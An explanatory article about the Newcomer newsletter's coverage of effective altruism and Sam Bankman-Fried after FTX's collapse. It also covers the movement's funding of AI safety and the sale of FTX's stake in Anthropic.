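# How the Newcomer newsletter covered effective altruism after the collapse of FTX

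## What is Newcomer, and how were effective altruism, FTX and AI safety connected?

Newcomer is a newsletter and podcast about startups and venture capital, which the American journalist Eric Newcomer founded in October 2020. Two years later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the newsletter reported on the investors who had backed its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good for others. Some of his money funded AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including human extinction. FTX had also bought a large stake in the AI company Anthropic. These connections gave a newsletter about venture capital reason to cover EA.

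### Eric Newcomer's newsletter and its income

Eric Newcomer began covering technology after the Washington Examiner, his first full-time employer, laid him off. In 2013 he became the first employee of The Information, a subscription-only technology news site, as Simon Owens (2024) recounts in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business*. He moved to Bloomberg in 2014 and covered startups there for nearly six years, while his editors kept asking him to tone down his opinions. When he left to write under his own name, he promised subscribers "me saying what I actually believe", a phrase he repeated in *A Newcomer Baby & Reflections on Newcomer's Five Year Anniversary* (2025). Newcomer has mixed reporting and opinion from the start. Its podcast was called Dead Cat in 2022, when Eric Newcomer hosted it with two other journalists, Tom Dotan and Katie Benner.

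Newcomer's readership is small by newspaper standards but unusually influential. It had 102,000 subscribers in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Eric Newcomer*, and has since advertised more than 106,000. In October 2025, Eric Newcomer said he had just over 2,700 paying subscribers and expected more than $3 million in revenue for the year, about $1 million of it profit. Most of the money comes from events, above all the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an invitation-only conference that he started in 2023 with friends who run the company Volley. Owens reports that events brought in at least three quarters of the income in 2024, with investors paying $1,600 for a ticket and founders $150.

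AI companies both speak at the summit and sponsor it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke in 2023 and her brother Dario, its chief executive, in 2024, according to Newcomer's *Dario Amodei, Ali Ghodsi & Nikesh Arora to Speak* (2026). Anthropic's product chief spoke in November 2025. *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025) lists the sponsors of that event, which include Nvidia, Oracle and several firms that rent out computing power, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Liquid AI, which builds its own models, is a sponsor for 2026. At a 2023 summit, the journalist Casey Newton also interviewed the director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker for EA causes.

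Eric Newcomer writes openly about this conflict of interest. He hopes that so many venture firms sponsor his dinners that readers won't think he is indebted to any one of them. This is a fair response to concerns about individual firms, but it is less convincing as a response to concerns about the industry as a whole.

### From earning to give to AI safety

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. They observed that charities differ enormously in what they achieve per dollar, and concluded that donors should compare them as dispassionately as investors compare companies.

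The same comparison applies to careers. Suppose a graduate can take a charity job at $60,000 a year, or a trading job that leaves $240,000 a year to give away. Taking the charity job gives the charity one worker, who may be only slightly better than the person it would otherwise have hired. The donations from the trading job can pay for four workers. Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. The calculation leaves out any harm the job does, and it assumes that the donor will remain committed to giving while earning a high salary.

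Part of the movement later turned to AI. Effective altruists rank causes by how many people a problem affects, how neglected it is and how far extra money would help. At first this ranking favoured global health, and malaria nets were the standard example. Some effective altruists then adopted longtermism, the view that people who may live in the distant future matter morally and that protecting their prospects is a priority now. With 8 billion people alive, a grant that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If everyone who might be born over the next hundred thousand years is counted too, the figure is far larger than any malaria charity could achieve. Advanced AI looked like a possible cause of extinction, and very few people were working on the danger.

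The weak point in this reasoning is the one-in-a-million estimate. A charity can count bed nets and estimate deaths from malaria, but nobody can observe how much a research grant changed the odds of extinction, so the result depends heavily on the judgement of whoever supplies the probability.

### Bankman-Fried's rise and the collapse of FTX

In 2013, MacAskill made the case to Bankman-Fried for earning to give, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Bankman-Fried was then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and already a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. He went to work for the trading firm Jane Street, and in autumn 2017 he started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.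 They planned to give away half the profits. Most of the early staff came from the movement, and so did the capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

The partnership lasted about half a year. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried did not separate the firm's own capital from the money it traded with. "It was all one pool," she said. In April 2018 the other four managers offered to buy him out if he stepped down as chief executive. He refused, and they resigned along with roughly half of the 30 employees. Bankman-Fried rebuilt Alameda from Hong Kong with a few close allies, and in spring 2019 he opened FTX.

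The exchange made Bankman-Fried a billionaire, and in 2022 he began giving on a scale the movement had rarely seen. The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of his philanthropy, included AI safety among its causes. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher from the movement, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it unpaid. TIME reported more than $160 million in gifts to EA causes in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill.

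On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's balance sheet consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange with a large holding of FTT, announced that Binance would sell it. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. Binance agreed on 8 November to buy FTX but abandoned the purchase the next day. On 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned. More than $8 billion of customers' money was missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and on 28 March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

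### The cost to the movement

The Future Fund's staff resigned hours before the bankruptcy filing. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for their grants. They expected the fund to break many of its commitments, but gave no total. Researchers and small organisations that had planned around the money had to look for funding elsewhere.

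Some recipients had to return grants they had already received. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several sister projects, settled with the FTX estate, the bankrupt company's remaining assets, which court-supervised managers collected to repay customers and other creditors. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* (2023) that it had paid $26,786,503, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, put the British charity's repayment at $4,246,503.16, in a passage quoted in *habryka's quick takes*. Effective Ventures also decided to break up, making each project a separate legal entity.

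Within days, MacAskill tweeted that he did not know which was stronger, his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He argued that anyone who had misused customers' money had abandoned the movement's principles, which forbid fraud even for a good end. He added that he was ashamed if goodwill gained from his ideas had helped make a fraud look respectable.

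### The warnings of 2018 and the charge of complicity

The talk of deception soon met an awkward fact: people inside the movement had complained about Bankman-Fried years earlier. A week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) cited a person with knowledge of the discussions who said that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had considered allegations of unethical practices at Alameda and taken no action. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019. (He was also an investor in Semafor, as the article discloses.)

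TIME reported much more in March 2023, based on interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous, and on documents from the period. At least three people had personally warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others had also warned Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The complaints were that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had relationships with subordinates and refused to adopt ordinary business controls. In a paper prepared for the confrontation of April 2018, Alameda's managers wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Bouscal, who stood beside Mac Aulay during one of her calls with MacAskill, recalled that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side. Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay. Some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier office politics, which may be part of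 why the warnings had so little effect.

Critics think money gave the movement's leaders a reason to ignore warnings about Bankman-Fried. The subheading of a New Yorker essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, says the leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had "every incentive to ignore warnings". This explanation fits 2022 better than 2018, when Bankman-Fried ran a small firm that had just lost half its staff. By 2022 he was funding a good part of the movement, Beckstead was running his fund, and MacAskill was recommending him. That spring MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

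Those accused said little for a long time. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned from the law firm Mintz, and Karnofsky did not respond. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) wrote that his own lawyers had opposed any public statement. When he had a post ready in March 2023, Mintz objected that it could taint witnesses and, as he recalls, came close to threatening to resign. He also wrote that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter was a good investment, and that he himself had only meant to put Bankman-Fried and Musk in touch.

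The evidence suggests that the leaders did not know of the fraud. Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, pointed out that the trial supported this finding, because three of Bankman-Fried's associates who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and he knew. The people who complained in 2018 do not claim to have warned of a crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019.

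But the critics mostly asked why people who had heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, and that he had lied during his first months at Alameda, continued to let him benefit from their reputation. Effective Ventures conceded that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern", but it kept the details of the investigation private, citing witnesses' confidences and legal privilege. The Charity Commission's inquiry does not answer that question either, because its finding that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly", reported in *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted 'Diligently' Protecting Funds*, concerns how they protected the charity's money after the collapse.

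Effective altruists disagreed about how much they were to blame. In the comments on MacAskill's post, one urged the movement to present itself as a victim of Bankman-Fried, like his customers. Another replied that the movement had supplied FTX with people, resources and a style of reasoning that helped motivate the crime.

A second million dollars is worth much less than the first to someone spending on themselves, but a donor can buy nearly as many malaria nets with the second as with the first. Such a donor might therefore judge bets by their average payoff alone. If a bet doubles a fortune with a probability of 51 per cent and otherwise wipes it out, each round raises the average by 2 per cent. A donor following this rule would keep playing, even though the chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840. A former Alameda employee, commenting under a pseudonym on the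 statement by Beckstead and colleagues, remembered Bankman-Fried saying that he had bet the whole company on FTX despite giving FTX less than a 20 per cent chance of success.

In the same discussion, Bouscal rejected this as the main explanation. His contempt for legal safeguards and his belief that rules did not apply to him had alarmed her, and she did not think he had learned either from effective altruism. She suspected that he cared more about power than about doing good, but asked readers to give that guess hardly any weight. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a theory that praises large bets is most dangerous when held by someone who already ignores the rules, but a taste for risk would not by itself lead someone to spend customers' deposits.

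Semafor's reporters thought that MacAskill had ignored red flags, and attributed this to an ordinary wish to see the best in people one relies on. They added in his defence that a philosopher and a charity may have lacked the expertise to assess allegations about a trading firm, and that investigating them was ultimately a job for regulators, the police and journalists. Bankman-Fried was still posing for magazine covers almost until the week FTX failed.

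## What did Newcomer report and argue when FTX collapsed?

Newcomer published four pieces about FTX between 8 and 15 November 2022. The first three were mainly about the venture investors who had backed the exchange. Effective altruism became a theme in the fourth, a podcast episode with a short essay. In it, Eric Newcomer argued that journalists had gone easy on Bankman-Fried because they shared values he professed.

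### The investors' losses

On 8 November, the day Bankman-Fried announced that he was selling FTX to Binance, he emailed his investors. Eric Newcomer obtained the email and published it in *Read Sam Bankman-Fried's Email to the Investors He's Ghosting*. He wrote that many of the investors seemed to have had no warning. He thought FTX's collapse was the closest thing yet to a second dot-com crash, and the company's valuations explain why. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's most successful venture firms, had joined a $420 million funding round in October 2021 that valued FTX at $25 billion. Three months later, investors including Paradigm put in $400 million at a $32 billion valuation.

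The next day, *Sequoia's Bad Year Just Got Much Worse* (Newcomer, 2022) covered Sequoia, which stood to lose $210 million. Its year had been going badly before FTX failed. In 2021 Sequoia had set up a fund that could hold shares in its best companies indefinitely after they went public, and the endowments and pension funds that moved money into the fund could not withdraw it for two years. Then holdings such as DoorDash, Airbnb and Zoom fell sharply, and for some of these clients Sequoia became one of their worst managers of the past twelve months. One source told Eric Newcomer that Sequoia and other investors had begun to learn of FTX's cash shortfall only in the previous couple of days. The rest of the post, including the account of FTX's pitch to investors promised in the subheading, is for paying subscribers.

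By 11 November, Eric Newcomer's tweet comparing FTX with the dot-com bust had gone viral. In *A Dot-Com Level Unwinding?*, Newcomer (2022) asked whether the comparison held. Newcomer, who finished high school in 2008, put the question to four investors who might remember the crash, including Mark Cuban and the 76-year-old Howard Morgan. Their answers are behind the paywall. In the free part, Newcomer anticipates the blind-spot argument by writing that Bankman-Fried had convinced the mainstream press that he was the smartest guy in the room and "had almost everyone fooled".

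Jason Calacanis, an early investor in Uber, rejected the dot-com comparison later that month in Newcomer's *Going All-In on the Tech/Media War (w/Jason Calacanis)* (2022). He said dot-com founders had believed they would eventually make their companies profitable, whereas crypto insiders were buying tokens to sell on to the public. His estimate that 99 per cent of crypto was fraud or incompetence was a guess based on meetings he had sat in. The comparison with 2000 conveys how shocked investors were, but Calacanis had a point about causes. FTX went under because its customers' deposits were missing, which is a different kind of failure from never making a profit.

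### The blind-spot argument

Eric Newcomer first criticized his own judgment, admitting in tweets on 9 November that FTX "was really a blind spot for me" and that he had believed much of the glowing coverage. He had found it compelling that Bankman-Fried was a good Democrat with "a real worldview (EA)" and a smart trader who didn't buy into crypto. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter about the technology business, later quoted the tweets.

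Six days later he extended this to his profession, in the essay that introduces Newcomer's *SBF in Shambles (w/Teddy Schleifer)* (2022). Eric Newcomer wrote that reporters had been much more sceptical of Binance than of FTX, yet FTX was the one that went bankrupt. He attributed their weaker scepticism of FTX to Bankman-Fried's effective altruism, his pedigree, his scepticism about crypto and his Democratic politics.

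Several things about Sam Bankman-Fried might have lowered reporters' guard. His promise to give his money away made getting rich look like a public service. Both of his parents taught law at Stanford, and he was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. He also talked about crypto like an outsider. In an interview recalled on the podcast, he all but conceded to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that some tokens ought to be worth nothing. Such candour can make listeners less suspicious, even when it should make them more so. Eric Newcomer said on the podcast that reporters had been "rooting for him to succeed" because Bankman-Fried was "our type of guy", and Newcomer included himself in the criticism.

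Eric Newcomer then made a stronger claim in the essay about Bankman-Fried's motives, agreeing with what he called the subtext of recent tweets by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Newcomer wrote that Bankman-Fried's "performative virtue" now appeared to have been "an obvious cover for his private transgressions", and that the left had been more susceptible because it shared many of Bankman-Fried's professed values.

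The claim about reporters does not depend on the claim about motives, because reporters could have gone easy on a sincere effective altruist for the same reasons. Thompson made this point in Stratechery by setting out three possibilities: Bankman-Fried believed in his causes and mismanaged his business, he used them cynically to hide a fraud, or he saw himself as a saviour whose ends justified fraud. In each case, Thompson argued, people assumed that a man with the right ambitions and politics must be running the right sort of business. He blamed a general habit of judging founders by their aims beyond business, and thought venture capitalists were as prone to it as journalists.

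Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried managed his image deliberately. According to Semafor, he later admitted that he had hidden his donations to Republicans because he knew reporters would dislike them. This shows that he tailored his politics for the press, but not that his effective altruism was a pretence.

Eric Newcomer agreed with Andreessen only in part. Republicans were already using the scandal against Democrats, but Newcomer called it "ridiculous" to expect the federal government to have singled out FTX when the company's own investors seemed to know nothing. He did think the Securities and Exchange Commission should have regulated crypto as a whole more aggressively. He wrote that reporters could not uncover every scandal and that the main responsibility lay with the company and its major shareholders. He compared the press's failure to the implicit bias that the left often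 complains of in others, and did not think it was corrupt or even conscious.

These limits leave a fairly modest claim, that Bankman-Fried would have met more scepticism with a different persona and different politics. They also create a difficulty, because if the investors' ignorance excuses the regulators, it partly excuses reporters too, who had less access to FTX's accounts than its shareholders did.

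### Effective altruism and fraud on the podcast

The podcast, recorded on the day of the bankruptcy, was harsher about effective altruism than the essay. The guest, Teddy Schleifer, who covered wealth and philanthropy for the news site Puck, described members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, going out of their way to say that they opposed fraud. The conversation then turned to whether they were entitled to say so. One argument was that utilitarians will accept anything if its benefits outweigh its harms, so they should accept fraud in a good cause too. Another was that people who had taken Bankman-Fried's money should either defend what he did or admit that they had never been true believers.

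That is a false choice, because even someone who judges actions only by their results can condemn a fraud that costs customers billions and ruins the causes it was meant to fund. One of the speakers had already made a similar objection half-jokingly, saying that if Bankman-Fried had been stealing for charity, the trouble was that he had brought the whole movement down with him. A fraud that nobody discovers is a harder case, and to condemn it the movement's leaders had to rely on their stated rule against doing harm for a good end.

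### Dotan's challenge to Schleifer

Tom Dotan, Eric Newcomer's co-host, accepted that a philanthropy reporter like Schleifer could not have discovered the hole in FTX's accounts. But he said that by writing about Bankman-Fried so often, Schleifer had helped build Bankman-Fried's reputation and given him access to the people he wanted to meet. Dotan pressed Schleifer on whether he felt partly responsible.

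Schleifer defended covering the donations, saying they were news regardless of where the money came from. Bankman-Fried was one of the five or so biggest Democratic donors in the country, he spoke at congressional retreats, and his operation had bought a townhouse on Capitol Hill where it entertained legislators. Schleifer conceded that coverage helps the people it covers, just as many interviews helped Pete Buttigieg when he ran for president, but he didn't think it was a journalist's job to turn down good interviews. He added that he didn't think much about the consequences of his reporting.

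Eric Newcomer was inclined to blame the magazine writers who had spent a lot of time with Bankman-Fried. Dotan agreed that anyone writing a full profile had a duty to ask whether the business was sound. He also pointed out, and Schleifer agreed, that FTX had looked stable because it spent the year rescuing failing crypto companies, and that the business press had not asked why it should be immune when the rest of the industry was falling.

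Schleifer's defence justifies the decision to cover the donations but is less convincing on how to cover them, because reporting on Bankman-Fried's plans to give away a fortune meant assuming that he had one. Schleifer also cheerfully mentioned that stories about Bankman-Fried brought Puck subscribers, which gave him a commercial reason to keep going.

### Other explanations for the soft coverage

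The contrast with Binance is weak evidence for the blind-spot argument, because reporters had other reasons to distrust Binance. In July 2022 Jeff John Roberts, Fortune's crypto editor, described it as "radioactive" to regulators, while Bankman-Fried had kept out of trouble.

Coinbase, a publicly traded American crypto exchange, is a better comparison. It tracked how favourably the press and the internet treated crypto companies, and people who had seen the figures told Semafor that FTX scored slightly higher for years. In August 2022 the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published long articles on the same day about the failings of Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and both compared him unfavourably with Bankman-Fried. The Times took Coinbase's revenue from audited accounts, but for FTX it used a rough figure that Bankman-Fried had emailed.

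Semafor's article, written by a former Journal reporter, attributed the contrast partly to politics. Armstrong had told his staff in 2020 not to discuss politics at work, and the press had turned on him. But the two men also treated reporters very differently. Armstrong gave few interviews and snubbed journalists on Twitter, while Bankman-Fried answered his phone and leaked stories. A reporter who depends on a source for news has a reason to stay on good terms with him whatever his politics. And some of the critical coverage of Coinbase came from its own workers. Nathaniel Popper, who covered crypto for the Times, said that current and former employees came to him with accounts of discrimination after he wrote about Armstrong's memo. (Bankman-Fried's stake in Semafor may have given it a reason to look hard at other people's coverage, or a reason not to.)

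Another possible explanation is that Bankman-Fried's money influenced the press. Soave (2022) raised this in the headline *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?* Eric Newcomer explicitly rejected corruption as an explanation. Money also could not explain Newcomer's own blind spot unless he had taken some of it, and nothing suggests that he had.

Newcomer's podcast *SBF Plays Crypto Savior (w/Teddy Schleifer & Jeff John Roberts)* (2022), released on 5 July, before the collapse, complicates the argument further. None of the speakers idealized Bankman-Fried's motives. Roberts thought he was rescuing crypto companies largely to acquire their customers cheaply. One speaker called effective altruism "very smart PR framing", because a donor whose project fails can say that it was always a long shot. Another wondered about conflicts of interest when the head of an exchange also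 invested in other crypto companies, and Roberts said that he wasn't totally clear how FTX and Alameda fitted together. That was the right question to pursue, but the conversation moved on to how rich Bankman-Fried was.

The hosts and their guests saw through the public relations but missed the fraud. Perhaps Bankman-Fried seemed too respectable for anyone to pursue the matter, which would be an example of the blind spot. But the hosts and guests may just have lacked the knowledge and the time. In November one speaker recalled thinking that Alameda was Bankman-Fried's private fund and that its dealings were nobody else's concern. When Katie Benner, the third host, messaged the others that week to ask whether FTX was dead, Dotan told her it was probably just some weird fight with Binance.

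### Sequoia's checks and Sequoia's profile

FTX's investors had more at stake than the reporters, and they missed the problems too. Eric Newcomer said on the podcast that, for the moment, he believed Sequoia's claim that it had known nothing. FTX had no ordinary board with investors on it, and Alfred Lin, the Sequoia partner mainly responsible for the investment, was not a crypto specialist. Newcomer said that without an outside check on the accounts, investors were relying on the company's honesty. FTX did have an auditor for its international business, but Semafor described the firm as little-known and unorthodox.

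Some other investors told Eric Newcomer privately that they had "outsourced" their due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before investing, to Sequoia. This is probably the most valuable piece of reporting in the episode, because it shows how confidence can spread without any new information. Once Sequoia had invested, the next firm could take that as proof that someone had looked at the books, and a reporter could take the resulting valuation as proof that the business was sound. This could happen even if nobody involved admired effective altruism. Sequoia defended itself in a letter to its own investors, saying that it researched companies thoroughly and that its business was to take risks, some of which would fail.

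But Sequoia had also fallen for Bankman-Fried. It had commissioned an admiring profile of him for its website, which described him playing a video game while pitching to the firm's partners. After the collapse, Sequoia replaced the profile with the letter. Eric Newcomer called the profile propaganda. Bullough, in *The fall of crypto takes down 'effective altruism'*, called it "bonkers" and noted that Bankman-Fried had invested in Sequoia. The profile suggests that his persona won over people well outside the left-leaning press, which fits Thompson's broader version of the argument better than Eric Newcomer's.

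One large venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to invest in any of FTX's funding rounds, according to Albergotti (2022), in *Andreessen passed on FTX, and made a killing selling tokens*. A person with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that some partners had not trusted Bankman-Fried, and that the lack of a board and the headquarters abroad would have raised questions. If so, an outsider could have spotted warning signs without seeing the accounts. But the firm never got as far as due diligence, and people easily remember having had doubts once a company has failed. The firm also already owned part of Coinbase, an FTX rival, and venture firms seldom back two competitors. That stake meant that Andreessen, whose view of the press Eric Newcomer partly endorsed, had money in a competitor of FTX.

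The essay doesn't make the comparisons needed to tell these explanations apart. If shared values protected Bankman-Fried, conservative publications with the same access should have questioned him harder before November 2022. If access protected him, the softest coverage should have come from the reporters he spoke to most, whatever their politics, and a founder with unfashionable views who took every call should have received similarly soft coverage. If people were deferring to Sequoia, the questions should have become gentler after October 2021, and later investors' files should cite Sequoia's involvement in place of their own checks. Even with these comparisons, the effect of effective altruism would be hard to separate from that of the other three traits. On the available evidence, it probably helped Bankman-Fried with some reporters, but there is no good reason to think it mattered more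 than his availability or his famous backers.

### Later episodes

The podcast returned to FTX several times. In *Taylor Swift Tickets, FTX & Twitter*, an episode from before Thanksgiving, Newcomer updated listeners on messages that Bankman-Fried had since exchanged with a reporter. In the conversation with Calacanis, the hosts complained that people who despised the media still depended on it to know what was going on, and they credited CoinDesk with showing that something was wrong at Alameda.

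At the end of December, Dotan left for the Wall Street Journal. In *Does That Mean the Cat's Dead?* (2022), Eric Newcomer said the show would probably focus more on the business of technology and less on how journalists cover it. He departed from that plan within two weeks by inviting Taylor Lorenz of the Washington Post to discuss the amateur Twitter and YouTube accounts that had drawn huge audiences during the collapse. In *Business Tea, the Creator Economy Downturn, Twitter Drama & TikTok's Chinese Influence* (2023), he again pointed out that the big scoop had come from CoinDesk, though some critics refused to count a trade publication as "the media". He asked Lorenz how an ordinary reader could know which of these accounts to trust, and wished there were something like a scorecard of who got their stories right.

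## What happened to FTX's stake in Anthropic, and how close was the company to effective altruism?

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, it held a large stake in Anthropic, which few people outside AI research had heard of. The free parts of Newcomer's posts on the collapse do not discuss the stake, so the details here come from Anthropic, court filings and other news outlets. Selling the stake eventually raised about $1.3 billion for FTX's customers and other creditors. Anthropic also had ties to effective altruism that did not depend on Bankman-Fried and that outlasted his investment.

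### How FTX bought the stake

Some reports date the purchase to 2021 and others to 2022 because the deal had two steps. An entity linked to Alameda committed $500 million in October 2021, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the crypto site Decrypt. The money became about 44.54 million preferred shares when Anthropic completed its second funding round, the Series B, in 2022. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the same month and number of shares.

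Anthropic announced the round on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). It put the total at $580 million and named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also invested. Both later pleaded guilty to fraud. Anthropic had raised $124 million in 2021, so the $500 million was about 71 per cent of the funding it had announced by then. The company had around 40 employees and had not yet released its chatbot, Claude.

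The $500 million bought 13.56 per cent of the company, which implies that Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion. By January 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84 per cent, according to court filings cited in *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024). Many articles round this later figure to 8 per cent. FTX had not sold any shares in between, but its stake had been diluted. When a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, each existing share represents a smaller part of the whole.

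### Shares without votes

Dario Amodei and Bankman-Fried moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances put them in touch soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected rapid progress in AI and cared about safety. But he said he had also seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him only non-voting shares.

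If Amodei's account is right, owning 13.56 per cent of Anthropic gave Bankman-Fried no formal say in how it was run. A stake of that size would not have given him control even with voting rights. He could still have had informal influence, since a young company that needs far more money has a reason to keep its largest backer happy. Amodei was also recalling events more than two years after the collapse, when he had good reason to stress how careful he had been.

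On this account, Amodei was more cautious than MacAskill, who vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, or the investors who relied on Sequoia's vetting. His caution protected Anthropic but not FTX's customers. Anthropic still took the money and publicly named Bankman-Fried as its lead investor.

### The sale of the shares

In 2023, interest in chatbots made Anthropic one of the most sought-after startups in the world. Perella Weinberg, the investment bank handling FTX's assets, quietly began offering investors hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of FTX's Anthropic shares, Semafor reported. The bank halted the sale that June.

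In February 2024 the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell the shares in portions, at times it chose, and the judge agreed later that month. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* noted that the price was uncertain because reports of Anthropic's valuation ranged from $15 billion to $18 billion. At those valuations, a 7.84 per cent stake was worth between $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion.

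The estate sold most of the stake in March, when 24 buyers agreed to buy 29.5 million shares, according to The Block. They paid $884 million, or about $30 a share. An investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi bought more than half of the shares for nearly $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* also lists purchases of nearly $100 million by Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, and over $44 million by funds managed by Fidelity. Haqshanas reported in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the estate later sold its remaining 15 million shares at about the same price, for more than $450 million.

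The estate received about $1.34 billion in total, roughly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The court documents from March show that Jane Street spent much less than that, although Grigera Naón attributes the whole amount to it.

### Why the profit was no defence

Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to tell the jury how well the Anthropic investment had done, but Judge Lewis Kaplan excluded the evidence as irrelevant. Bankman-Fried was charged with taking customers' money by deceiving them, and that crime was complete once he had used the money without their consent. Whether the investment later gained or lost value had no bearing on whether he had deceived them. At the sentencing, Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for repaying his victims out of the winnings. An appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence on 12 June 2026,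 according to the *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*.

The argument for large bets could not justify the investment either, because FTX's customers had deposited their money with an exchange and never agreed to back an AI company.

### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A 17 per cent rise on the first day took that to about $1.75 trillion, eight per cent of which is $140 billion. In October, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) made a similar calculation using 7.84 per cent and a valuation of $1.5 trillion, noting that it left out later dilution.

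That caveat matters a great deal because Anthropic issued many new shares to investors and employees after January 2024, so FTX's old holding would have become a much smaller part of the company. A better method is to multiply the number of shares FTX owned by their price. Basis Desk's figure by this method is $43.28 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17, about 32 times what the estate received.

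This figure is right only if each of FTX's shares had been split into ten by the time of the listing, because 44.54 million shares at $97.17 come to only $4.3 billion. Such a split very likely happened. With it, FTX's holding would have shrunk from 7.84 per cent of Anthropic to about 2.5 per cent in under three years, which is heavy dilution but much easier to believe than a fall to about a quarter of one per cent without it. Huxiu's estimate before the listing, of more than $30 billion, also fits only if there was a split.

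Bankman-Fried has complained to the New York Times about the administrators who sold the shares. They missed an extraordinary gain, but they could not have known that in 2024. Holding the shares would have meant making another large bet with customers' money. Customers had already waited more than a year to be repaid, and the estate owed them a fixed sum in dollars, based on prices in November 2022.

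### Founders, staff and early investors

Effective altruists were among Anthropic's main backers before Bankman-Fried invested. Jaan Tallinn, who had also lent money to Alameda, led the 2021 funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an early investor from outside the movement. He met Amodei through the woman Amodei later married, and told Big Technology that he had invested in the person more than the idea.

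Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving before they started the company. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities could do the most good. Amodei later signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as did another co-founder, Jack Clark. Signatories publicly promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Ben Mann, also a co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 explaining why he now identified as an effective altruist. These details come from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026 by Transformer, a site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

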